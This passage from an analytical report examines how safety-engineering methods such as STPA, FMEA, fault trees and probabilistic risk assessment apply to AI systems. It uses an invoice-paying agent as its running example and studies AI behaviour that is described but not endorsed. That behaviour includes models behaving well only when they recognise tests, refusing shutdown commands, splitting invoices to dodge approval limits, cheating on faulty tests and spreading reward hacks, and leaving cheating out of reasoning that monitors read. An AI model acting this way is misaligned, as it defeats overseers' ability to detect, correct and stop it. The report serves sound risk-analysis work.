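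Their model is a single control loop, in which a person controls a system that contains an AI, using commands such as new instructions or an emergency shutdown. Barrett and colleagues go round the loop and ask how the AI could cause each element to fail. They place uncertainty about goals and capabilities in the controller's process model, meaning the beliefs on which the person acts. They describe six ways in which those beliefs could be wrong:

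| What the controller believes | What is actually the case |
|---|---|
| Training rewarded what the developers wanted | Training rewarded something slightly different |
| The model pursues the goal that training rewarded | The model learned another goal that looks the same in tests |
| Good behaviour in tests shows that the model has good aims | The model recognises tests and behaves well in them |
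| The safeguards are strong enough for this model | The model is more capable than the tests showed |
| The model is capable enough for the job | The model is too weak, and people are relying on it |
| The model will behave in use as it did in training | Conditions have changed and nobody has noticed |

The analyst only needs to ask what the controller would do, or fail to do, because of each of these mistakes, not which one the controller is making. For example, a manager who thinks the invoice agent is too simple to negotiate with suppliers will not check whether several small invoices belong to one order.

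The AI's motives matter little at this stage. In one scenario, the AI has its own goals and obeys commands only when they don't interfere with those goals. In another, it refuses a command because obeying would put the system into a dangerous state. This refusal is well-intentioned and may be right, but in both scenarios the person in charge can no longer stop the system.

Several other scenarios concern only human behavior. A company may depend on an AI so heavily that nobody is willing to switch it off. A government may relax its rules after a few accident-free years that were due to luck. These scenarios would be worth listing even if everyone knew the AI's goals exactly.

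Barrett and colleagues tried their list on an invented case in which an intelligence agency uses AI agents to search chat messages for bomb threats. They found the list straightforward to use and many of its entries relevant. This is weak evidence because they wrote both the list and the case and, as they acknowledge, did not compare their approach with any other.

The state-based definition is also hard to apply to general-purpose models, because it requires a hazard to be a state that the system never needs to be in. It fits the invoice agent, which never needs to pay a forged invoice. But a general-purpose agent may need internet access for one customer's work and be dangerous with that access in another setting. The analyst then has to write separate hazards for each use, which brings back the problem of listing the uses.

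Goals become relevant again when the analyst chooses a remedy. If training rewarded something slightly different from what the developers wanted, they can write tests that distinguish the two. If the model can distinguish tests from real use, more tests of the same kind may only produce more good behaviour in tests.

### Assessments with conditions and an end date

Khlaaf and colleagues considered it improbable that Codex would help anyone build a weapon, because the model was too weak. They could have included that condition in the rating, as in "improbable for a model that cannot design a large program". The conditional rating might still be true today, and a reader could see from the condition why it does not apply to current models.

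OpenAI defines a level of hacking capability that it calls Critical. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its then-unreleased model Astra had reached this level, so it increased its testing of safeguards to suit a Critical model.

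This is a good way to handle the doubt, because tests can establish only a minimum level of ability. A success proves that a model can do a task, but Ziosi and colleagues point out that a failure may mean only that the testers allowed too few attempts or too little computing power, or gave the model worse tools than later users will have. Claude Mythos Preview's 3 successes in 10 attempts show how easily too few attempts could mislead a tester. If a model succeeds 30 per cent of the time, a tester who stops after three attempts has about a 34 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) of seeing only failures and recording that the model cannot do the task.

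Pass-or-fail levels also hide progress. The attack on the easier network had 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 on average and Mythos Preview 22. A company that counted only completed attacks would have rated Opus 4.6 the same as a model that could not get past the first step. Counting steps would have given the company some warning.

Someone also has to check periodically that the condition still holds. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain that in established industries a safety case covers a given use in a given environment, and engineers keep it up to date from the start of development until they retire the system. Feakins and colleagues criticize safety cases for frontier AI for concentrating on the decision to release a model. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of careful decisions throughout its development, and that a lack of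 crashes in tests is only part of the evidence.

An expiry date has to reflect how fast the models are changing. AISI measures hacking ability by the length of the tasks that a model can complete with 80 per cent reliability, where length means the time a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months. Its estimate the previous November had been 8 months, and newer models then surpassed the projections, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. With a doubling time of d months, the length grows over m months by a factor of

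2^(m/d)

Over a year, that is growth by a factor of 2^(12/4.7), or about 5.9. An assessment that is valid for a year would therefore still be in force when models could complete tasks almost six times as long as those in its evidence. To keep the growth below a factor of two, the company would have to repeat the assessment about every four months.

A fixed date is therefore less important than a list of events that require a new assessment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has both. OpenAI formally reviews the framework at least once every 12 months, and must make updates if a model's capabilities change materially or new integrations raise the risk, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. For the invoice agent, the company could write a trigger next to each assumption:

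| Assumption | Trigger for a new assessment |
|---|---|
| The agent runs on the model that the company tested | The developer changes the model |
| The agent can pay only suppliers on file | Anyone changes the agent's tools or permissions |
| The agent cannot get round the bank's limits | A test anywhere shows a similar model getting round such limits |
| Staff phone suppliers about new bank details | A spot check shows that staff have stopped phoning |

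Triggers depend on somebody noticing a change. Before OpenAI's September incident there may have been no change to notice, because the gap in the network restrictions already existed when the model found it. The safety case had been wrong from the start, and an earlier review of the same documents might well have repeated the mistake. Trying to break the assumption would have been more likely to expose the mistake. OpenAI made more such testing a condition of ending the pause.

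Training adds another difficulty because the model changes during the run, so an assessment made at the start soon becomes outdated. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should need structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration, and acknowledges that the "emergent complexity" of each new level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

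### Hazards that nobody listed

Even if a team describes the agent's access, defines its hazards as states and repeats the work every few months, it may not know whether its list of hazards is complete. Barrett and colleagues know of no method, including STPA, that guarantees a complete list. Published lists of AI risks can remind a team of hazards it might overlook, but Ziosi and colleagues cite a warning that such lists may give a misleading impression of completeness.

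Older industries have never had complete lists of hazards either. The two workshops on the London warfarin service probably missed about 80 risks, and nobody would conclude that the service should close. But staff in a stable service discover hazards over time, and the ones they fix usually stay fixed. Aircraft designers have even longer to learn, because a type of aircraft may fly for decades. AI developers may replace a model within months, and the new model may have abilities that create hazards the old one never had. New hazards can then appear faster than developers discover them through experience.

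A daily cap on payments and a command that stops the agent both limit the damage from schemes that nobody has thought of. Such safeguards are probably the best protection against an incomplete analysis, but they work only if the agent can't get round them, so assessors still have to judge its capabilities.

Capability is hardest to judge for AGI. Barrett and colleagues say it is an open question whether their framework can be applied to AGI or to AI far beyond human ability, and that there can be no evidence on this yet. Their study covers one simple loop in normal operation. It leaves out groups of AI agents, AI that modifies itself, and systems with no single controller, all of which feature in many worries about AGI.

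They do see one encouraging precedent. Engineers have applied STPA to organisations in which a chief executive controls thousands of people who together know and can do far more than the executive. Barrett and colleagues accept that an AI might differ in its speed and in how widely it could deceive. Another difference is that employees have separate interests and sometimes report one another, while copies of one model may have no reason to.

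It may also be impossible to control an AGI, in which case there would be no effective control structure for an analyst to draw. Barrett and colleagues suggest that trying to draw one would still be worthwhile, because it could show the designers that they should not build the system. But the analyst would have to recognise from the diagram that the system is uncontrollable. A diagram of OpenAI's training run, drawn from its safety case on 19 September, would have shown a model with no connection to the live internet and a monitor to detect any such connection.

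## Do the methods hold if the system works against its safeguards?

Engineers developed most of these methods for faults that occur without intent. Corrosion in a storage tank, for example, is no more likely in the places an inspector cannot reach, so an inspector who examines 90 per cent of the metal can expect to find roughly 90 per cent of the corrosion. A saboteur who knew which places the inspector could not reach would drill there, and the inspection would miss the hole.

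An FMEA detection rating is the same kind of average. Suppose 80 per cent of the invoice company's spending goes on purchases above 10,000 dollars, which a manager has to approve. If the agent misreads amounts at random, a manager reviews about 80 per cent of the money at stake. If the agent asks a supplier to split a purchase into three invoices below that limit, a manager reviews none of it. The agent did this only to follow its instruction to pay on time, so a safeguard can fail as it would under deliberate evasion even when nobody intends to evade it.

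FRAM has a similar limit, because its analysts assume that people and machines are doing their best. In the month-end example, a forged invoice gets through because it happens to arrive during the rush. A forger who knows about the rush can time the invoice to arrive then.

The question therefore covers more than AI with hostile goals. Safeguards also lose their value when several fail together, or when training makes failures harder to see. There is better evidence about both problems than about hostile goals.

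### Two reviewers with the same blind spot

Suppose two people review every payment, and each misses 1 per cent of the errors. If their misses are independent, both miss the same error with a probability of 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. But suppose a tenth of each reviewer's misses have a shared cause, such as a badly designed form that misleads everyone. The form then defeats both reviewers on 0.1 per cent of errors, and each has another 0.9 per cent of misses of their own. The probability that both miss an error is about

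0.001 + 0.009² = 0.00108

or 1 in 925. More than ten times as many errors get through as the simple multiplication suggests, and extra reviewers hardly help:

| Reviewers | All misses independent | A tenth of misses shared | Half of misses shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 | 1 in 199 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 999 | 1 in 200 |

Reliability engineers call this correction the beta factor. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) applies it to groups of language models that vote on an answer. The paper also counts the voting program as a part that can fail. If that program gives a wrong result once in 200 times, adding more models cannot bring the failure rate below 1 in 200.

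The correction requires an estimate of the shared fraction, which may be very high for copies of one AI model. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed work to another, and an ordinary program scored the results. When both agents ran on the same small model, one failed on 39.4 per cent of tasks and the other on 37.2 per cent. If these failures had been independent, both agents would have failed on 14.6 per cent of tasks, but both failed on 36.3 per cent.

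By the beta-factor formula, a shared cause would account for about 97 per cent of the more reliable agent's failures. If the same fraction applied to two reviewers who each miss 1 per cent of errors, both would miss about 1 error in 103, so the second reviewer would add almost nothing. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because reviewers who rarely fail may share fewer of their misses, and in a handoff the second agent can inherit the first one's mistakes. Still, Pan and colleagues are right to cite this study as a reason not to multiply the reliabilities of agents that run on the same model.

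Using a different model for the second agent weakened the link significantly, but choosing one from a different company as well made no significant further difference. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models (2025)* compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models and also found that the company had only a small effect. Sharing a developer raised the rate at which two models gave the same wrong answer by about 7 percentage points in a set of 349 models and by 2 points in a set of 71. More accurate models agreed more in their mistakes, so better models may not make better second reviewers.

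*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law? (2026)* reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. If the errors had been independent, a majority vote of 15 models that were each only 70 per cent accurate would have been correct about 95 per cent of the time.

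Different models do not always fail together, though. Tunctürk's team had three models read the official hazard statements for nine chemicals, ten times each. On the seven chemicals with more than one statement, one of the two weaker models failed in 7 of 69 runs and the other in 30 of 70. If their failures were independent, they would have failed together about three times, but the majority vote failed only once. This evidence is weak because the first model's seven failures all came from a single chemical. A company that relies on several AI reviewers has to measure how often they fail together on its own work.

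### One cheat leads to another

Agents can also fail together because they see one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on 20,111 agents, with each design fixed in advance. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The agents received programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Their instructions forbade them to get around the test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the problem.

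Seven per cent of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Some problems may be easier to cheat on, which would inflate this gap. In a more controlled comparison, Vaid planted one accepted cheat in the record. Cheating rose from 44 to 96 per cent for one OpenAI model and from 17 to 58 per cent for another.

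An agent's failure rate can depend on what it sees other agents do, so an analyst cannot measure it once and treat it as fixed. Suppose four agents work in turn, each with a 7 per cent probability of cheating. If they act independently, all four cheat in about one job in 42,000. If each later agent sees the previous agent's cheating marked as accepted, and this raises its own probability of cheating to 94 per cent, all four cheat in about one job in 17.

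Small changes in wording also affected how often agents cheated. In the first round of the team experiment, before there was any work to copy, 33 per cent of agents cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Thirty of 68 agents working alone cheated when given that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 agents working in teams without it.

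The most awkward result for an FMEA involves an AI reviewer that read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. This would earn the reviewer an excellent detection rating. But the cheats stayed in the shared record, nearly all marked as rejected, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them went on to cheat. An analyst who stopped at "reviewer rejects the code" would have missed this effect. Vaid proposes testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread.

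Cheating also spread in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbours and none of it was labelled "accepted". Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Warnings from honest agents reduced the share of all agents cheating after three rounds from 30 to 12 per cent. But none of the 3,055 agents cheated when the networks moved on to a second problem. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

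None of this shows that the agents wanted to defeat their overseers. They had a rule against cheating, but in most of the team experiments they also had a sign that cheating would be accepted, and they often cited it as permission in their written reasoning. They could also see code in the record that worked, which may have been enough to lead them to cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the rates of cheating may be very different in other kinds of work. The experiments do establish that a good result for one agent is poor evidence of how a team will behave.

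### Fewer mentions, more shortcuts

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misconduct. An analyst might list this monitoring as a safeguard and give it a good detection rating, but the rating may no longer be accurate after further training.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google examined a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the pressure against shortcuts also acted on the model's written reasoning. Over the run, words associated with cheating became 61 per cent less frequent, but features of the model's solutions that suggest cheating became 26 per cent more common. The share of cheats that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. A developer who watched only the words associated with cheating would have concluded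 that the model was improving.

If the number of cheats rose in proportion to those features, there were about four times as many silent cheats at the end (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2). In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, Google found that mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant. This supports the view that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change.

These figures come from one small run, and they do not show that the model meant to hide anything. Training can produce concealment without intent, much as birds that eat the moths they can see leave mostly well-camouflaged moths after many generations. If training penalises visible cheating, it favours whatever lowers the penalty, which may be honest behaviour or cheating that the model does not mention.

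In an FMEA, a team rates occurrence and detection separately, as if they were independent, but in Google's run the same pressure changed both. Someone who rated occurrence by counting mentions of cheating would have lowered that rating just as detection got worse. To avoid this, a developer needs a measure of cheating that isn't used in training, such as the features of the solutions in this run.

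### Assuming the worst

STPA avoids some of these problems because the analyst assumes the worst conditions instead of estimating how likely they are, and does not need a theory of the agent's motives.

This is an advantage, but the analyst still has to describe the worst case. For example, much of the manager's feedback comes from the invoice agent. Taking the payment figures from the bank instead helps only if the agent cannot influence those figures, so the analyst has to judge the agent's capabilities.

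The analyst also has to limit which safeguard failures to consider together, because no design is acceptable if every safeguard may fail at once. An analyst who approves any design has therefore assumed that the system cannot do certain things. With a more capable system, those assumptions are the part of the analysis most likely to be wrong.

### Methods made for opponents

Security specialists have always had to plan for intelligent opponents. One of their tools is the attack tree, which looks much like a fault tree but has an attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it below.

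In a fault tree with several routes to an accident, improving the safeguard on any route makes the accident less likely. An attacker, however, chooses the easiest route. Suppose a burglar can enter a warehouse through the door at a cost of 500 dollars in tools and effort, or through a window for 50. Installing a stronger door that costs 5,000 dollars to force makes no difference, because the burglar would use the window anyway.

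Security analysts base these cost estimates on what known attackers can do. A more capable opponent may find some routes much easier than estimated, or take one that isn't in the tree, as OpenAI's models did in AISI's Zero Energy network.

STPA-Sec extends STPA to deliberate attacks. In *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*, Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026) argue that accidents and attacks arise from the same design flaws and differ mainly in intent, so one remedy may prevent both. They tested the method in a wargame about a drone swarm guarding a military base, in which an AI agent lets one person supervise the whole swarm.

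A blue team used STPA-Sec to anticipate attacks and choose defences. A red team with only partial knowledge of the system used a modified version to plan attacks. Both teams listed the same four losses, but the blue team ranked loss of life first and loss of sensitive information last, while the red team ranked loss of sensitive information first. The teams also found most of the same hazards, though the blue team missed the hazard of a drone becoming uncontrollable.

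The red team devised 21 attacks, of which 20 were relevant to the system. The blue team had not anticipated 11 of them, and 10 would have succeeded at least in part. Walsh and colleagues conclude that STPA-Sec enables defenders to anticipate attacks. The blue team did anticipate 10 of the 21, but there was no comparison with a team using another method, so nobody can tell how much STPA-Sec contributed. Settling some of the outcomes also required practical tests.

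The exercise is better evidence for having a red team at all. Without full knowledge of the design, a second group with a different aim found attacks that careful defenders had overlooked. But the attackers were people trying to defeat an AI system, rather than an AI system working against its owners. A wargame tests defences only against opponents as good as the red team. A company could add a stronger AI model to the red team, but if that model is a copy of the one being tested, the two may share blind spots. A red-team model with hostile goals may also have a reason not to report everything it finds.

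### The model as an insider

In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Microsoft's chief executive, Nadella (2026), proposes that companies treat AI models like employees who might betray them. His reason is that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or come under someone else's control, not that models are "necessarily malicious".

Nadella advises companies to assume from the start that a model is compromised. Controls on what the model can reach and do should sit outside it, where it cannot alter them. Every significant action should leave a record that people can read and the model cannot change. No model should check its own work, and an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task. The invoice company had no command to stop its agent mid-task, so it would benefit from this advice whatever the agent's goals are.

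Nadella also recommends using a variety of models that test one another, but warns that this can end in "nested black boxes", with one opaque model monitoring another. The studies of shared failures are another reason for caution, since two models with different names may still make the same mistakes.

The proposal sets aside the problem of giving a model the right goals, which Nadella calls the hard problem of alignment. That is reasonable for a company that buys its models and cannot retrain them, but the company then depends on people who can tell a harmful action from a useful one. A manager can spot a strange payment in a list, but a perfect record of a program's 10,000 lines helps much less if the agent that wrote them is a better programmer than anyone on the staff. Nadella accepts that more advanced models will need more advanced containment but does not describe it.

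Copies of a model tend to fail together, so catching one disloyal copy is evidence about all of them, an advantage companies lack with disloyal staff. Suppose the checks catch 99 in 100 of an agent's attempts at theft, and the company withdraws every copy after the first catch. The agent's first attempt then has a 1 in 100 chance of success, and it gets a second only if the first succeeds. But the 99 per cent rate has to hold for the agent's best attempt, and people have no reliable way to measure that for an agent more capable than they are.

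## Can the risks be given probabilities?

To decide whether a 99 per cent chance of catching theft is good enough, a company also needs to know how often people attempt theft and how much harm a successful theft would cause. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) combines such numbers. The analyst breaks an accident into smaller events, estimates the probability of each, and uses these estimates to calculate the probability of the accident, usually with two kinds of diagram.

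### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree starts from an unwanted outcome, the top event, and works back to its causes through logical gates. At an AND gate, all the causes must occur, so the analyst multiplies their probabilities, provided the causes are independent. At an OR gate, any one cause is enough. For two independent causes A and B,

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B)

If A and B can't both happen, the last term disappears.

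Suppose the invoice company wants to know how often a forged invoice will lead to a theft. A thief gets the money only if a forged invoice arrives, the agent accepts the new bank details, and the phone call to the supplier fails to expose the forgery. The call fails if the employee skips it or dials the number on the forged invoice. The figures here are invented:

- 10 forged invoices arrive each year
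- the agent accepts 20 per cent of them
- the employee skips 4 per cent of the calls
- the employee dials the wrong number 1 per cent of the time

The phone check therefore fails 5 per cent of the time, and the company can expect 10 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.1 thefts a year, or one every ten years. The tree also shows that no single mistake is enough to lose the money. It has two minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of failures that cause the top event, and each includes a mistake by the agent and one by the employee.

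An event tree runs forward from a starting event and branches wherever a safeguard may work or fail. Suppose the company has just paid a thief 8,000 dollars. The bank flags half of such payments in time to recall them. The weekly review catches 40 per cent of the rest before the thief can collect another 8,000 dollars.

| Bank flags the payment | Weekly review catches it | Times per year | Loss (dollars) |
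|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Not needed | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.02 | 8,000 |
| No | No | 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.03 | 16,000 |

The expected loss is 0.02 × 8,000 + 0.03 × 16,000 = 640 dollars a year.

### Estimating accidents that have never happened

H. A. Watson of Bell Laboratories developed the fault tree in 1962 to study the launch controls of the US Minuteman missile. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system. Nuclear engineers now use these trees to calculate how likely different sequences of events are to damage a reactor's core.

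Fault trees let engineers estimate the probability of a rare accident from failures that are common enough to count. For example, aviation has a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. One aircraft would need about 114,000 years to fly that long, so nobody can check the limit by waiting. But airlines can count how often a pump fails. If an aircraft needs only one of its two pumps, and each fails once in 100,000 hours, the probability of losing both on a one-hour flight is one in 10 billion. This assumes that the pumps have no shared cause of failure.

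A large AI model has no components like pumps that a risk assessor can count. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a model may also fail in ways that nobody included in the diagram. The paper compares the traditional risk assessor's task to modelling a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running.

In 2017, Barrett and Baum published a fault tree of paths to a catastrophe caused by superintelligence, focusing on an AI that repeatedly improves itself. They based its structure on existing literature and offered it as a foundation for later calculations. A tree like this can show which safeguards would block which paths, even without probabilities.

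Touzet and colleagues sketch an event tree that is closer to current systems. It starts with a developer releasing a model that lacks adequate safeguards and can create convincing phishing schemes. The branches depend on whether criminals adapt the model, whether existing defences detect the attacks, and whether the attackers compromise critical infrastructure. The outcomes range from minor disruption to widespread power failure. The branches are sensible, but calculating the probability of a power failure would require a probability for every branch.

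### Bands instead of exact numbers

Wisakanto and colleagues' answer is to estimate within broad bands. Their method, PRA for AI, comes with a spreadsheet that was still an early test version in 2025. An assessment proceeds roughly as follows:

1. The assessors choose how detailed the assessment will be and describe the system.
2. They go through a list of the system's aspects: what it can do, what it knows, what its surroundings allow it to do, and which parts of society it could affect.
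3. For each aspect, they hold the others fixed and imagine this one at its highest plausible level. They ask what harm the AI could cause by doing something well, and what harm it could cause by failing.
4. They write scenarios that lead step by step from the aspect to a harm.
5. They give each scenario one of six severity levels, up to global catastrophe.
6. They estimate how likely each step is, combine the estimates, and choose one of nine likelihood levels. The highest covers odds from 1:1 to 1:10, and the lowest covers anything rarer than one in a trillion.
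7. They record their evidence and assumptions. If team members disagree widely, they compare their reasoning and keep the highest estimate that remains.
8. The spreadsheet looks up each pair of levels in a table, converts it to a risk level from 0 to 9, and produces a report card.

For step 6, a simple scenario might be

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

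The bands show uncertainty that exact figures would hide, but that uncertainty grows quickly when assessors multiply the bands together. If each of the three probabilities lies between 1 and 10 per cent, their product lies between one in a million and one in a thousand. The true value is unlikely to be at either extreme, because all three estimates would have to be wrong in the same direction. But this can happen if the same optimistic assessor made all three.

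### How a risk matrix can rank risks wrongly

The table in step 8 is a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. Matrices are common in safety work, and Touzet and colleagues give the UK's National Risk Register as an example. Matrices are easy to read, but they can rank risks in the wrong order.

Suppose a risk matrix has one likelihood band for 1 to 10 per cent and another for 10 to 100 per cent, and a single severity band for losses between 10 and 100 million dollars. Risk A has an 11 per cent chance of costing 11 million dollars, and risk B has a 9 per cent chance of costing 90 million. Both have the same severity, but A is in the higher likelihood band, so the matrix ranks A at least as high as B and usually higher. Yet the expected loss is 1.2 million dollars for A and 8.1 million for B.

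Moving the boundaries only shifts the problem to other pairs of risks. The error is most likely when the rarer risk is also the more severe one, as is common with catastrophes. Unlike a risk priority number, a matrix can use bands that represent real probabilities and losses, but converting them to a level discards much of that information.

PRA for AI's report card has a further limitation. For each group of aspects, it shows the highest risk level among the scenarios. Wisakanto and colleagues chose this because averaging in small risks would understate a large one. But ten independent scenarios that each have a 1 per cent chance of happening together give a nearly 10 per cent chance that at least one will happen. The report card would look the same with one such scenario as with ten, although a separate table counts them all.

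### Putting numbers on cyberattacks

SaferAI, an organisation that works on managing AI risks, has tried to produce actual figures. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) model nine kinds of attack, from amateurs' phishing to espionage by states. For each, they calculate

yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

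They estimate these four factors without AI, then ask how AI would change each one. Because the factors are multiplied together, a modest change in every factor has a large combined effect. If AI raised each one by 50%, the harm would be about five times as great (1.5⁴).

| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| The steps of an attack | MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 tactics |
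| Risk without AI | Reports from governments, police and security firms, case studies, and expert review |
| The AI's ability | Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws |
| The effect of that ability on attacks | Nine security experts for one kind of attack, and a language model for the other eight |

Experts use the AI's benchmark results to estimate its effects in the world. An expert considers an AI that can solve a particular benchmark puzzle and estimates how many criminal groups would then attempt ransomware attacks on small companies, or how often they would get past a given defence. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) had already tried this approach on a single scenario, criminals sending targeted phishing emails to a large US company.

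Getting estimates from experts is slow. The ransomware model has ten factors, and each needs an estimate at five levels of AI ability, so every expert had to make 50 estimates. Each estimate included a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them. The experts then discussed their answers and estimated again. Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts to find nine who would take part. For the other eight kinds of attack, they got the estimates from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answered as five imaginary experts with different backgrounds.

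Monte Carlo simulation combines the experts' answers. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range, and multiplies the values. It repeats these steps many times, and the spread of the results shows how uncertain the overall estimate is.

The best AI of late 2025 increased the expected harm in seven of the nine models, most of all for phishing by amateurs. No single factor explained the increases across the models, where AI sometimes brought in more attackers and sometimes made each attack more likely to succeed or more damaging.

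The estimates vary widely. Ransomware against small companies was the only attack that both the people and Claude assessed. The people's estimate of the increase in risk was larger than Claude's, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. Claude's probabilities were within 6 per cent of the people's on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. In the people's results, a few extreme cases also raised the average increase so much that it was larger than at least three quarters of the simulated outcomes.

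In two models, espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to reduce the risk. Claude's explanation was that current tools would hinder skilled attackers. Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause: the estimates without AI allowed for rare, very costly attacks, whereas Claude often gave narrower and more even ranges. Suppose an attack usually costs 1 million dollars but costs 100 million one time in a hundred. The average is about 2 million. An estimate that leaves out the rare case will be 1 million, so the risk seems to halve even though the real risk hasn't changed.

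Eight of the nine models therefore depend on an estimator that gave lower totals than people did in the only direct comparison. But Murray and colleagues also assume that attackers have full use of the AI, with no working safeguards, and that defenders do not respond, which makes the results higher. They advise against using the exact figures to make decisions.

The results also go out of date quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55 per cent of Cybench, and the most capable AI in the risk models can solve the hardest tasks in both benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra has since broken into AISI's hardest simulated company network, so the highest capability level in the risk models may now be too low.

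Another problem is that multiplying the probabilities of an attack's steps can understate the risk. If an attack has ten independent steps and each succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the whole attack succeeds about 11 per cent of the time. But an AI that is good at one step is probably good at the others. If the same skill decides every step, the attack could succeed nearly 80 per cent of the time. Murray and colleagues reduce this problem by asking experts for the probability of each step given that the previous one succeeded, though this condition is hard to keep in mind.

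An analyst can represent such connections in a Bayesian network, a diagram that shows how the probability of each event depends on others. SaferAI's models use a simple one. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using these networks to decide when a cyber risk has become unacceptable. Jackson and colleagues explain that the networks can include defences as well as attacks, but warn that the number of estimates grows very fast as an event depends on more conditions. An event that depends on ten yes-or-no conditions needs 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination.

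### Why loss of control is harder to quantify

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) considered a numerical model of what could go wrong when an AI company uses coding agents on its own software. They rejected the idea for three reasons.

There is no agreed list of the steps by which an AI might escape human control. MITRE could catalogue the methods used in cyberattacks because criminals have carried out so many of them. An event tree also needs a starting event, and a gradual loss of control may not have one. For example, staff might approve an AI agent's changes a little faster each month until nobody is really checking them.

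There are also no past catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. Murray and colleagues at least have data on cybercrime to start from, though it is poor because victims often hide attacks and criminals rarely report their failures.

Finally, tests of what models tend to do are less developed than tests of what they can do. This matters less for cybercrime, where an analyst can assume that criminals want money, than for loss of control, where the AI's own tendencies are one of the main things the analyst needs to know.

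Carlucci and colleagues used STPA and FRAM instead, along with a related method for studying early plans. These methods can reveal a missing safeguard without a probability estimate, but they can't show whether the remaining risk is one in a hundred or one in a million.

### What zero accidents can prove

A record with no accidents does contain some information. If each trial has a probability p of an accident, the chance of getting through n independent trials without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, a statistician sets this chance to 5 per cent and solves for p:

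p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If the invoice agent has handled 3,000 invoices without a theft, the company can be 95 per cent confident that the theft rate is below about one in 1,000 invoices. An airline would need about 3 billion flight hours without an accident to be equally confident that its accident rate is below one per billion hours.

The calculation works only if the trials resemble the situation that matters. Suppose the company wants to know how often the agent accepts a forged invoice, but only six of the 3,000 invoices were forged. It then has only six relevant trials, and the exact formula gives an upper limit of 39 per cent. If thieves start sending more forgeries, the figure of one in 1,000 will no longer hold.

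Safety tests of AI models have the same weakness. A developer that runs 3,000 tests without seeing deception can set an upper limit on how often the model would deceive in similar tests. The developer cannot apply that limit outside testing if the model can recognise when it is being tested. Repeating one test 3,000 times also gives much less information than testing 3,000 different situations.

The record for catastrophes is even shorter. People have used AI chatbots widely for about four years without a catastrophic loss of control. If each year counts as one trial, the upper limit on the risk is 53 per cent a year. This is the highest risk that the record can't rule out, not an estimate of the actual risk. Even this weak limit assumes that next year's models will be like those of the past four years.

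### Asking the experts

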